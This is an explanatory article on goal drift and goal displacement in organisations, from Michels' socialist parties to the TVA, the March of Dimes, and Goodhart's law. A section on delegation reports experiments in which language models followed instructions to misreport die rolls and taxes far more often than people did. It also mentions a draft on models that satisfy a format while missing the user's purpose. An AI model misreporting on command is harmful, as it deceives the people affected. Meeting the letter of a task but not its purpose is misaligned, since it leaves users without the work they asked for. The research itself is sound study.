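# Goal drift in large adaptive systems: how keeping a system stable can displace its purpose

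## What goal drift is and how to tell when it has happened

Goal drift occurs when what a system actually pursues gradually moves away from the purpose people gave it, without anyone deciding on the change. It can affect large systems that adapt over time, such as government agencies, firms, charities, markets and, more recently, networks of AI agents. Sociologists have studied the process since Robert Michels described it in German socialist parties and unions in 1911. They call it goal displacement when people come to treat a means, such as a rule, a measure or the organisation itself, as the end. Managers and lawmakers adjust such systems for years to make them stable, efficient and safe. Much of the writing on drift is about how this work can make keeping the system going a priority, even though that isn't part of its official purpose.

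The Townsend organisation, which campaigned in the United States for the interests of older people, is a small example of goal drift. As the movement declined, its leaders accepted a change from political action to recreation, and members who had joined to campaign now met for company. *Organizations*, an encyclopedia survey of organisational sociology by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, describes this as a by-product replacing the purpose, since the fellowship had grown out of the campaigning.

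### The terms

An official goal is the purpose that a law, charter, mission statement or instruction sets out. Official goals tend to be loose. *Goals or Outcome Statements*, from OpenStax's management textbook, gives the example of a university that aims to be "the school of first choice", and says such goals are loose because they have to be acceptable to many constituencies.

An operative goal is the aim that best explains what a system does when its aims conflict. In a 1961 article, the sociologist Charles Perrow looked for such goals in an organisation's operating policies. He later studied a general hospital where control had passed from trustees to doctors and then to administrators. He found that its official goals had changed only gradually, while its operative goals, as shown by its policies, had changed a great deal. The hospital had concentrated on poor Jewish patients, but it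 turned to middle-class Jews and gentiles, put more weight on research relative to teaching, and started programmes that competed with non-Jewish hospitals, which it had previously avoided doing.

A principal hands a task to an agent, who has some freedom in carrying it out and better information than the principal. A charity's donors, for example, are principals, and its staff are their agents. Principals can rarely observe the goal directly, so they watch a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for it. Researchers who suspect that microfinance lenders have moved away from the poor, for instance, look at average loan size, because wealthier clients take bigger loans. This proxy is imperfect because poor clients who have prospered also borrow more.

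Goal drift is a change in what a system pursues, whether or not anyone notices. Management scholars often write about "mission drift", but they do not always mean the same thing by it. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, defines it as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. That definition suits the study of reputations, but it implies that a charity can drift because the public has misread it, and that a change nobody outside notices is not drift.

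### Failure, succession and revision

A system may fail at its purpose because the job is hard rather than because its goal has drifted. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the example of Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israel out of the country's nuclear programme. Anyone who assumes that the service is trying to keep Israel out can still predict its behaviour well, for example that it will interview security staff and try to intercept Israeli messages. One sign of drift would be officials turning down a better way of catching spies because it threatened their department's budget.

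Sociologists have not always distinguished failure from drift. Blau and colleagues complain that many published examples of goal displacement have nothing to do with goals. In some, the organisation used a poor method or stuck to one that had stopped working, and in others the researcher applied an unrealistic standard. Lalitha A R and Claude (2026) try to build the distinction into their definition in *When the Means Become the End*, a draft about language models that proposes an experiment but does not run it. They describe a model that fills in every section of a research log but never makes clear why the paper mattered. They count this as a means displacing an end only if the user stated the purpose, the output meets the required format but misses the purpose, and neither factual error nor misunderstanding explains the miss. An investigator looking at a government agency could reasonably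 apply the same exclusions.

Goal succession is the open adoption of a new goal after an organisation has reached or abandoned its old one. Legitimate revision is a change to a goal still in force, made by people with the right to change it, as when a legislature amends an agency's statute. In the 1950s, Thompson and McEwen warned against treating goals as constants. They argued that setting goals is a recurring problem for every organisation, because goals depend on what society wants done or will agree to support. An agency that keeps strictly to a forty-year-old purpose may not be serving anyone.

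Succession and revision differ from drift because somebody decides on them. The difference can be hard to see because, as Grimes and colleagues point out, an organisation's actions can shift first and its leaders can then revise its identity to match. Announcing the revision makes the goal official from then on, but it is poor evidence that anyone chose the earlier shift. A new mission statement can also accompany a promise to undo a shift. Facebook's stated mission was to make the world more open and connected. After critics said the company had strayed, its leaders adopted a new statement about building community, and its advertisements admitted that it had to do better on fake news and data misuse. Grimes and colleagues read this as Facebook telling the public that it was bringing its actions back into line with its identity. They also argue that a shift away from an organisation's image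 can benefit the organisation, so a finding of drift does not show that the result is bad.

### The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

The classic study of goal succession is David Sills's *The volunteers* (1957), about the American polio charity now called the March of Dimes. President Franklin D. Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Baghdady and Maddock's *Marching to a Different Mission* quotes its mission as "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio. According to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, by 1954 the foundation was the country's leading health charity and took in nearly half of all donations to health causes, even though tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were all larger threats to public health. That year it organised a field trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine on 1.8 million children. The news that the vaccine worked came on 12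 April 1955.

Reporters asked the foundation's president, the lawyer Basil O'Connor, what it would do next. According to the health campaigner Mary Lasker, in an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), he called mental health the country's greatest single problem and said the foundation was considering it. It chose arthritis and birth defects instead, and Lasker told her interviewer she did not know what had changed O'Connor's mind. In 1958 the charity shortened its name to the National Foundation and announced that it would take on diseases much more common than polio. Time's *Medicine* column reported that it had raised $560 million in its twenty years and was now fighting with another foundation over which of them had the right to a large disease field. Since then, by its own account in March of Dimes' *Uniting to Beat Polio* (2006), the charity has paid for research and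 programmes on birth defects, premature birth and low birthweight.

By the definitions above, this is succession, because the leaders changed the goal deliberately. The foundation had very nearly reached its original goal, and they picked another, announced it publicly and changed the foundation's name. O'Connor said that the plans had been "many years in the making", according to an earlier item in Time's *Medicine* column.

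Blau and colleagues raise a complication about this case. Any goal can be a means to a further goal, so whether the goal changed depends on the level at which one looks. The foundation replaced its goal if that goal was to beat polio, but it changed only its means if the goal was to research disease, to preserve the organisation, or to keep its executives in positions of prestige (the reading they trace to Michels).

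The sequence of events lends some support to the idea that preserving the organisation came first, since the foundation already had its organisation when it chose a new disease. *The Man in the Middle*, Dartmouth Medicine's admiring history of O'Connor, says that the foundation "had to look for another reason for existence". Mental health, arthritis and birth defects have little in common medically, but a national fund-raising body could take up any of them. However, Lasker, who wanted the mental health option, thought O'Connor had the right kind of organisation for it, and that is a respectable reason for keeping one. Volunteers, local branches and the trust of donors take years to build. A leader who wanted to preserve the foundation and a leader who wanted to reduce illness could both have made the 1958 decision, so we can't infer the motive from it. To show drift, we would need evidence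 that the foundation had put something ahead of polio while polio was still its job.

### What "survival first" can mean

People who say that a system puts its own survival first may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The intention claim is that members want the organisation to last and act on that wish. It is true of O'Connor and his colleagues if they chose a new disease mainly to keep the foundation open, which letters or minutes could show.

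The incentive claim is that rules and rewards produce self-preserving choices even though nobody intends them to. Blau and colleagues observe that a legislature may fund a welfare agency simply to show that it is making an effort, then ignore the agency unless there are complaints. Staff in such an agency could care a great deal about their clients and still learn to avoid anything that might cause a complaint. Researchers can test this claim by comparing agencies under different rules, or the same agency before and after its rules change.

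This claim is easy to overstate. An organisation with an incentive to prolong a problem won't necessarily act on it, and is even less likely to act on it so much that it does more harm than good. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* responds to the popular version of the claim, that any body set up to solve a problem acquires an interest in prolonging it. The post allows that the effect is probably real in some cases, but asks whether fires would become rarer if a city abolished its fire department, or crime if it abolished the police.

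The survivor claim requires neither a motive nor an incentive. Most organisations that neglected their own survival have closed, so the ones left to observe look as if they had put survival first. *POSIWID*, a newsletter essay on systems thinking, correctly says that things which continue do so because they do things that can continue, and calls this a tautology. It also says that the purpose of any system under selection pressure is to survive and propagate, but this stronger claim does not follow from the tautology. A charity may have lasted because its work was popular, without anyone in it giving survival much thought.

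### A test based on conflicts

Statements that organisations need to survive are not very informative, and Blau and colleagues admit that many propositions of this sort are close to tautologies. They find it more useful to know what an organisation will give up to survive. This suggests a test in which an evaluator writes down the purpose as it stood at a given date, then finds decisions where survival and purpose favoured different choices and the people deciding could see both. Survival here includes budget, staff and size as well as legal existence. For each decision, the evaluator records which of the two prevailed and what was lost on the other side, then compares the results with a baseline.

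The vaccine trial is the most telling decision in the March of Dimes case, because a working vaccine was the one thing that could leave a polio charity with nothing to do. O'Connor pressed for the trial on the strength of a pilot study with 161 children, despite opposition from reputable scientists, and the foundation ran an emergency appeal to cover a further $20 million in costs. This is only one decision, and it may have felt less dangerous to the leaders than it looks, because if plans for a new programme really were years in the making, they already expected the foundation to outlast polio. Even so, the decision is evidence against the idea that self-preservation had displaced the fight against polio before 1955.

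Judging drift requires a baseline, because some self-protection serves the purpose. A charity that spends all its money on this year's patients has none left for next year's. If an agency chose survival in six of ten conflicts in both its first decade and its fifth, that ratio is not a sign of drift, even if outsiders dislike it. A rise from two in ten to six in ten would be a sign of drift, provided the conflicts were about equally severe. An agency under heavy political attack faces harder choices than it did in quiet years. Where earlier records are missing, an evaluator can compare the agency's choices with those of similar organisations, or with an estimate of what someone who cared only about the purpose would have done. Outcomes need a baseline as well. A housing office in a city with soaring rents may still be keeping them slightly lower than they would have been without it.

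The test gives opposite answers for two American movements in decline. The Townsend leaders accepted recreation and kept their members together. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had campaigned against alcohol, won prohibition and then lost it badly, but did not return to its earlier, broader welfare goals. Blau and colleagues take this to mean that ideological purity mattered more to the union than growth or even survival. Two case studies are too few to show how common either outcome is, but they do show that organizations don't always put preservation first. The test's answer also depends on the starting date, since the union's concentration on alcohol was itself a departure from its earlier welfare goals.

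The test needs records of the options that people rejected and a sample chosen without regard to outcomes. Both are hard to find, especially for organisations that no longer exist. The more serious difficulty is that the purpose must be definite enough for an investigator to tell when a decision conflicts with it. *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* (Warner and Havens, 1968) addresses this problem. An intangible goal is one whose achievement nobody can readily observe. Doctors could count polio cases, so the foundation knew when it had nearly succeeded. Kerr (1975), writing about reward systems that encourage the wrong behaviour, gives a contrasting example: "All Americans are entitled to health care." Hardly anyone objects to that goal, and it does not specify where the money will come from. Officials working under such a goal can present almost any decision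 as serving it, including a decision to protect their own budget. An investigator will then find no conflicts because the goal is worded so vaguely, whether or not drift has happened.

One partial remedy is to replace the vague purpose with the specific commitments that first defined it, such as which people to serve or how to divide the money. An investigator who checked only whether Perrow's hospital still cared for the sick would have found no change, but its policy on poor patients had changed. Choosing the commitments takes judgement, however, and an investigator who chooses them after seeing the results can find drift almost anywhere.

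### Stafford Beer's dictum

One response to vague and self-serving mission statements is to ignore them. Stafford Beer was a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. He held that "the purpose of a system is what it does", and saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose was something it constantly failed to do. Quality Digest quotes him as saying that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". In his book *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he described a car company that supplied spare parts by shifting them slowly between garages. The company may have seen this as a way of tying up less capital, but Beer, who was waiting for his car, saw it as a system for not supplying spare parts.

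The dictum that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) is useful when managers defend a failing arrangement by restating what it is for, a defense consultants often hear. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* quotes a reader who argues that people who know a system's results and keep it running have tacitly accepted those results as its purpose.

Taken literally, though, the dictum makes drift impossible to describe. If the purpose is whatever the system does, the purpose changes whenever the behaviour changes, so the behaviour has nothing to drift from. By the same reasoning, no system could fail or have side effects. The blog post points out that New York's buses carry passengers and also emit carbon dioxide. It then describes an imaginary department that exists to emit carbon dioxide, through a network of pipes along which people sometimes ride motorcycles. Both systems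 move people and pollute. But if each were offered a clean engine at no extra cost, the bus authority would have every reason to take it and the other department would have none. A list of the two systems' present effects would not have predicted the result of this small conflict test.

Beer's own writing is more careful than his slogan. In *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989), he says that the question of a health system's purpose has as many answers as there are interests involved, and that the purposes observers impute are probably idiosyncratic. He adds that an organisation's existence does not prove that it is effective ("witness universities") or efficient ("witness hospitals"). Judging effectiveness requires some standard besides what the organisation currently does, so Beer could not do entirely without stated purposes either. His slogan works better as advice on where to look for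 an operative goal, which can then be compared with the official one. An operative goal is still narrower than "what it does", because it rests on choices between conflicting aims and leaves out most of a system's effects.

### Whether organisations have goals at all

A more basic objection is that only people have goals. *Organizational goals* (Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues, 2018) calls the existence of definite organisational goals a longstanding and central premise, and sceptics reject it. They say that a charity itself wants nothing. Its president, nurses and donors want various things, and many of them take part for the pay or the company without sharing the stated purpose. The economist Richard Cyert and the organisation theorist James March described the firm as a shifting coalition with a "file drawer" of goals. Different groups get their way at different times, and because the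 firm attends to its goals one at a time, the goals never have to be consistent. On this view, "the organisation's goal drifted" is a loose way of saying that different people started winning the arguments.

An operative goal is a summary of behaviour and doesn't imply a collective mind. The concept is useful if it predicts decisions better than the official goal does, and with less effort than an inventory of everyone's motives. For example, someone who knew that Perrow's hospital now favoured middle-class patients could have made a fair guess at its next programmes without interviewing the administrators. The official goal doesn't need a mind behind it either, because it is a text that certain people have the right to amend.

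The sceptics are right that any explanation has to refer to people. The hospital's policies changed as control of it changed hands, and a summary of the policies does not show that. The sceptics are also right that the summary will sometimes fail. If one group prevails this year and its rivals the next, no single aim explains the choices, so there is no operative goal that could have drifted. Cyert and March add that prosperous organisations have slack, a surplus that lets them pursue several goals at once. In good years they can often fund both their purpose and their own comfort, so most of the conflicts that are useful for the conflict test will come from lean years. An organisation that has known only good years may look more faithful to its purpose than it would be under pressure.

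## Delegation: how a purpose changes as it is handed down

The people who set a purpose for a large system usually hand it to delegates, who hand parts of it to others, and the purpose can change at each stage. The best-known account of this is *Political Parties* (1911), in which Robert Michels asked why a few officials ended up running socialist parties that stood for democracy. Michels had belonged to the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) from 1902 to 1907. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes the SPD as the first socialist party to reach a million members.

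### From delegate to permanent official

In *Oligarchy*, an abridged version of the book, Michels starts from the fact that ten thousand members cannot meet often, hear a single speaker or settle every dispute themselves, so they appoint delegates. At first the members control these delegates closely. Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect the chief of their league, and every member had to sign a written authority before their representative could negotiate over wages. Many early English unions chose delegates by lot or had members take turns.

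These arrangements broke down as the work became harder. Officials needed to understand wage bargaining and labour law, and choosing them by lot did not reliably produce people who did. In 1906 the German party opened a school in Berlin to train officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 went back to manual labour. Michels says that students who did not get a post tended to resent the party.

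Delegates who have held an office for some time come to regard it as their property. In theory the members can dismiss them, but nobody else knows the work, and the loss of a respected leader would embarrass the party. Leaders took advantage of this by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament gave up their seats after a disagreement with the members about a general strike, and the voters re-elected all but three. Officials also had a material reason to stay, since one who lost his post might have to go back to the factory. Jacobin, though critical of Michels, agrees that workers who become full-time politicians typically stop being working class.

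Meanwhile the members see less and less of what their officials do. Michels writes that they "must content themselves with summary reports" and an occasional committee of inquiry. He stresses that this happens without any change in the party's rules. The members still have every right to supervise their officials, but the business has grown too large and technical for people with other jobs to follow, so most of what they know about it now comes from the officials themselves.

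In the last step, delegates begin to make decisions that protect the structure they depend on. By 1911 the SPD had a treasury, newspapers and a large paid staff, all of which it could lose in a confrontation with the state. Michels argued that its leaders grew cautious for this reason, and that the organisation turned from a means into an end. He reports that even the party's radicals accepted this reasoning. Because they saw organisation as the only route to socialism, they took it to "comprise within itself the revolutionary content of the party", which would make it a betrayal of the revolution to risk the organisation for revolutionary ends.

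None of this requires cynical leaders. An encyclopedia article, *Michels, Robert* (2018), emphasises that Michels attributed the leaders' departures from their own norms to the demands of running a large organisation rather than to their motives. In terms of the three survival claims, his theory is mainly about incentives, although he also thought that long tenure changed people.

Michels documented the growth of a professional leadership much better than he did the change of purpose. *Michels, Robert* counts ten things that Michels called oligarchy, from the appearance of leaders to the point where the organisation's survival takes precedence over the revolution. Critics such as the political scientist Robert Dahl tried to separate them, because one can occur without the others. Entrenched leaders may pursue the founders' aims energetically, and at least one large union kept competitive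 elections for decades.

Whether a party's purpose has been displaced also depends on the baseline. Michels's ideal party was a group of believers who shared the founders' ideology, and any party that sought a majority of voters would fall short of it. The encyclopedia article lists collective bargaining and work in town councils, which served the members' immediate needs, as signs of displacement. If most members preferred higher wages now to a revolution later, leaders who bargained for wages were doing what their principals wanted. To show displacement, Michels would have needed cases where the members wanted a risky policy and the leaders refused it to protect the party, and the quarrels over the general strike come closest to this.

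### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The American sociologist Philip Selznick extended the argument to organisations of every kind. In *An Approach to a Theory of Bureaucracy* (1943), he pointed out that running an organisation creates problems that may have nothing to do with its goals. Someone has to recruit staff, settle quarrels and defend the budget. As this work fills more of the day, it replaces the official goal in practice, even if everyone still believes in that goal.

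In *Foundations of the Theory of Organization* (1948), Selznick called delegation "the primordial organizational act" and a precarious one. An organisation chart assigns a role, but the person who fills it is more than that role. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, explains that people reinterpret the demands of their roles and form groups that the chart does not show. The organisation needs these informal groups to deal with problems the formal system has not provided for, but they can also divert it from its purpose.

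Selznick's main evidence was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which he studied in 1942 and 1943. The US Congress had chartered this corporation in 1933 to develop a poor river basin in the South, chiefly through navigation works and electric power. According to Talking About Organizations' *Institutionalization*, the TVA's existence was controversial because it sat awkwardly between public and private enterprise and between federal and state government. It had promised to work through local people, and it ran its farm programme with the state agricultural colleges and their advisers. Selznick called this cooptation. Betz quotes him defining it as absorbing new elements into an organisation's leadership "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence".

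*Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012) summarises Selznick's finding that the arrangement won the TVA powerful allies, locally and in Washington, and held off dissolution long enough for the agency to build up its electric power business. But those allies had their own constituents to serve, and the TVA came to defend the interests of relatively prosperous farmers and to oppose conservation policies it was originally supposed to promote.

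This is stronger evidence of displacement than anything in Michels, because the conflict is specific. The farm alliance was at odds with conservation, and the TVA gave up conservation. It is less clear that the TVA gave up its whole purpose, since electric power was at least as large a part of its job. If its opponents would otherwise have closed it, the concession on conservation allowed it to build the dams. A study of one agency over two years cannot establish what would have happened without the alliance. *Power Plays* (SUNY Press), a later reanalysis of the TVA's early history, emphasises New Deal conflicts and "ruthless domination". If that is right, some of the change happened because one faction defeated another, and less because the organisation was adapting to survive.

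### Rewards that come loose from the goal

Members and staff also need a reason to stay. In *Incentive Systems* (1961), Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson divided the rewards an organisation can offer into three kinds. Material rewards are money and things with a money value. Solidary rewards, such as company and status, come from belonging. Purposive rewards are the satisfaction of helping a cause. Only purposive rewards depend on the stated goal, so someone who joined a union for its insurance, or a campaign for its dances, has no reason to leave when the goal changes.

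Clark and Wilson thought an executive's first concern is to keep providing these rewards, since an organisation ends when its contributors leave. They expected organisations that rely on material rewards to change their goals fairly easily, and those that rely on purposive rewards to find it much harder. This fits both the Townsend organisation, which relied on companionship by the end, and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had little besides temperance to offer its purists.

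Purposive organisations have a different weakness. Their members may fall out over what exactly the cause requires, so leaders are tempted to state it vaguely, which also helps to hide drift. Nor do material rewards always work against a purpose. A salaried nurse goes on treating patients after the enthusiasm of the hospital's founders has faded. (Pay that depends on a measured result is another matter, since people then work to the measure.)

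### The arithmetic of control loss

A purpose can also get lost among well-meaning people, because each passes on an imperfect version of it. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), the economist Gordon Tullock likened a hierarchy to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it goes down a line. Oliver Williamson turned the idea into a model of the firm in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967).

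If each handover preserves the same share *a* of the intention that reaches it, then *aⁿ* of the principal's original intention survives *n* handovers. For example, if *a* is 0.9 and there are five handovers, about 59% of the intention (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) reaches the people who do the work.

| Kept at each handover | After 3 handovers | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
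| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

Williamson wanted to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Suppose that every manager has five subordinates and that only the people at the bottom produce anything. With two handovers, the firm has 25 workers, who do the work of about 20 fully compliant ones, and 6 managers. That is the work of 0.65 compliant workers for each person on the payroll. With five handovers, it has 3,125 workers, who do the work of 1,845, and 781 managers, and the figure falls to 0.47. Each new layer adds output but increases the payroll by a larger proportion.

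The 59% figure assumes that the losses are independent. If an instruction with 100 parts passes through five delegates, and each drops a random tenth of the parts they receive, about 59 parts survive. If instead all the delegates object to the same ten parts, perhaps because those parts make extra work, the first delegate drops them, the others find nothing more to remove, and 90 survive. If each delegate drops a different ten of the original hundred, 50 survive. A 10% loss at each stage can therefore leave anything from 50% to 90% of the instruction at the end.

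Errors in amounts, unlike omissions, can cancel out, so a shared bias does far more damage than random errors of the same size. Suppose a minister wants an agency to spend 100 million on inspections, and each of five officials shifts the figure by 10 million, up or down at random. The typical error is about 22 million (10 times the square root of five), and on average over many orders the agency spends what the minister wanted. If all five officials shift the figure down because inspections make enemies, the error is 50 million.

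Feedback also changes the result. If someone checks each handover and restores half of what it lost, each stage keeps 95%, and five stages keep 77%. An inspector who visits the bottom of the chain and corrects everything there could bring the figure back to 100%. A principal who relies on reports passed up through the same five people would find it harder to correct the losses. If the reports also lose 10% at each stage, the round trip has ten stages and keeps 35%.

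Control loss becomes goal drift only if it grows over time. An agency that has always kept 59% of its instructions has a control problem but has not drifted. It would drift if it added layers over the years, going from three handovers to five, because the share of instructions it kept would fall from 73% to 59%. These losses would tend to favour the organisation's survival only if they were not random and the delegates shared a bias, as they would if officials at every level toned down bad news that might cost their own unit money. Michels and Selznick give reasons to expect such a bias, and the arithmetic shows how much it would matter.

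### How far an agency can move a policy

Political scientists have a different model, called bureaucratic drift. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast set out the standard version in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). Officials in this model understand their instructions but want something else. The model shows how far they can depart from those instructions before anyone stops them.

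Take a pollution rule and place its strictness on a line from 0 to 100. The House of Representatives would most like a strictness of 40 and the Senate 60, and each prefers a policy nearer its own ideal to one further away. They compromise on a law at 50. The agency that applies the law would like 70. To reverse the agency, both chambers have to agree on a new law. (The president's veto comes in below.)

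```
30        40        50        60        70        80
|---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|
          House     law       Senate    agency
          < no joint reversal >
```

If the agency moves policy to 70, both chambers would prefer 60, so they pass a law to bring it back. If it stops at 60, the House objects because policy is now 20 points from its ideal, compared with 10 under the original law. But the Senate has exactly what it wanted and will not help reverse the move. The two chambers cannot agree to change any policy between 40 and 60, because any change would make at least one of them worse off. The agency therefore picks 60, the point in that range nearest its own ideal, and policy has moved 10 points without a vote.

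The range depends on who can block a reversal. A president with a veto and an ideal of 75 would widen it to 40–75 if Congress could not override the veto, and the agency could then keep the policy at the 70 it wants. An election that moved the Senate's ideal to 48 would narrow the range to 40–48, and the two chambers would pull the policy back. The effort of passing a law also gives the agency more room. If that effort outweighs any gain of 5 points or less for each chamber, the agency can go to 65, because the Senate would gain only 5 points by reversing it. The economist Armen Alchian made the general point in 1965. *Origin of the Theory of Agency* quotes him as saying that some policing of managers is not worth paying for, because it costs more than the profits it saves.

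The word "drift" is a little misleading here, since the officials move the policy on purpose, though the lawmakers did not choose the change. The model also doesn't specify why the agency wants 70. Its officials may care more about clean air than Congress does, or they may expect a stricter rule to bring them a larger budget. An agency that feared for its survival might not use its freedom at all, and might stay close to the wishes of whichever committee controls its funds.

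Lawmakers know about this problem and try to prevent it. McCubbins and his colleagues argued that procedures such as public notice and hearings help considerably, because they alert the groups that backed the original bargain before a decision is final. Lawmakers also worry that their successors will undo the bargain, so they may give the agency's officials long fixed terms or secure its funding. Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in *Bureaucratic Drift, Coalitional Drift, and Time Consistency* (1992) that protecting an agency from the next Congress in these ways also leaves its officials freer to pursue aims of their own.

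### Why principals delegate anyway

Principals accept these losses because the alternative is often worse. Suppose Congress wants an outcome of 50, but local conditions push the outcome 10 points up or down with equal chance, and only the agency can see which. A fixed rule will miss by 10 every time. An expert agency can correct for conditions and hit its own target, so if it aims at 54, Congress misses by 4. Congress does better to delegate as long as the agency's target is within 10 points of its own. An investigator who saw only the 4-point gap would mistake it for a failure, when Congress accepted it in exchange for the agency's expertise.

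A principal therefore loses less through an agent with similar aims, which political scientists call the ally principle. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found behaviour consistent with it, as Congress gave agencies less discretion when the president came from the opposing party. However, the principle concerns the agent's aims while in the post, and a principal can usually check them only at appointment. If Michels was right that holding office changes people's aims, an agent who began as an ally may later want something different from the principal.

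The other reason to delegate is commitment, and here a difference in aims can help. A government may want low inflation and still be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. It can make a promise of low inflation credible by handing the decision to a central bank that it cannot easily overrule. Kenneth Rogoff argued in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that the government may even gain by choosing a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. But the independence that makes that promise credible would also make it hard for the government to correct the bank if the bank's aims later changed.

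### Delegating to a machine

All these accounts attribute the loss to the delegate or the chain of delegates. Experiments on delegation to AI suggest that delegating can also change what the principal asks for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by overstating their rolls. Some participants reported their own rolls, and others had a machine report for them. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine.

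| What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In the first study, the researchers assigned each of 597 participants to one of the four conditions. In the second, which had 801 participants, people in the machine conditions could report for themselves instead of delegating. About half delegated, regardless of how they had to give instructions, and those who did were about as dishonest as their counterparts in the first study.

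Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how dishonest each kind of instruction makes people feel. People like to think of themselves as honest, which is difficult when they write "if the roll is 2, report 6." Turning a dial towards profit gets them the same money but leaves the machine to misreport the roll. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a hint that one participant gave the machine in words: "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

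Loose instructions are probably not the whole explanation. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when people had to spell out every rule, a drop the researchers had not expected. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words and could be as vague as they liked. They classified only about a quarter of their instructions as asking for cheating, while independent raters classified 40% that way. Both figures are well below the dial's 85%. The dial may have encouraged cheating partly by presenting profit as a normal goal, though changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" gave similar results. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so they have not observed the proposed mechanism directly.

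These experiments concern a stage of goal drift that comes before preservation, in which a principal states a goal loosely and gets conduct that he would not have put in writing. A sales director who sets a revenue target and never asks how the staff reach it is in much the same position. The experiments contain no evidence about preservation itself, because the machine had no post to keep or budget to defend, there was only one handover, and the task ended after ten reports. The extra money went to the principal, so the machine was not putting its own interests first.

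Köbis and colleagues then gave the written instructions to 975 people and to four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which underreporting income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. When instructed to cheat fully, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied about 60% to 95% of the time. Reminders about fairness and integrity reduced the models' compliance, but a flat ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions reduced it most. AI companies have since replaced all four models, and current ones may refuse more often.

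The principal intended to cheat, and most of that intention was lost in a single handover to human agents. Measured by control loss, the agents performed badly, but in the tax task their refusals to cheat meant that money still went to the Red Cross.

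## Rules and measures that become ends in themselves

Principals who cannot watch the work they delegate can write rules for it and count what it produces. Rules make delegates reliable, since two clerks who follow the same rule will treat the same application in the same way. Principals can use measures to compare delegates, as when a minister checks which of a hundred hospitals is slowest. A written rule can also be passed down a chain of delegation more accurately than an explanation, because the last official can read the same text as the first. But officials often receive the text without the reason for it, and those who know only the text can follow only its wording.

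### How a rule loses its purpose

The American sociologist Robert Merton worked out what can follow from this in an essay of 1940, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). His argument has four steps:

1. An effective bureaucracy needs officials who behave reliably, so it demands strict devotion to the rules.
2. Devotion turns the rules into absolutes, which officials no longer connect with a purpose.
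3. Officials therefore fail to adapt when a case comes up that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
4. The habits that make the bureaucracy efficient in general make it inefficient in that case.

Merton compares the pressure to conform with the spare strength that an engineer builds into a bridge. An organisation instils more devotion to its rules than the work requires, to be sure of getting enough, and the excess leads officials to value the rules for their own sake. Promotion by seniority, pensions and regular pay rises reinforce this devotion by rewarding years of correct conduct. Merton thought vested interests only partly explained officials' resistance to change, because officials also take pride in the routines they have mastered.

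His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. He then went to Antarctica with Byrd, on a ship flying the American flag, and stayed at Little America, a base in territory to which the United States had a claim. The naturalisation bureau ruled that he had been out of the country and refused his papers, explaining that it could not treat Little America as American soil without intruding on international questions.

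If the residence rule is meant to show that applicants have formed an attachment to the country, time spent on an American expedition is hardly evidence against Balchen. The bureau's reason was not absurd, though, since few governments would want naturalisation clerks to settle territorial claims. Merton's essay explains how goal displacement can happen among conscientious people, but it gives no figures on how often rules fail in this way and does not show that the problem is common.

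### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Measures usually go wrong because people raise the number in ways the principal did not intend, whereas Merton's official goes wrong by following the rule too faithfully.

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law about British monetary policy, after governments tried to control inflation with targets for the money supply. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote the law, which holds that a pattern in the statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed on it for control purposes", because people change their behaviour when they know the data will be used to control them. Most people know the law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

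The social scientist Donald Campbell published a similar law in 1979. As Percival explains in a newsletter essay on public services, Campbell held that the more heavily people rely on a number to make decisions, the more they corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. Campbell's version adds a second harm, which is to the work itself. If a school is judged by its test scores, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets narrower.

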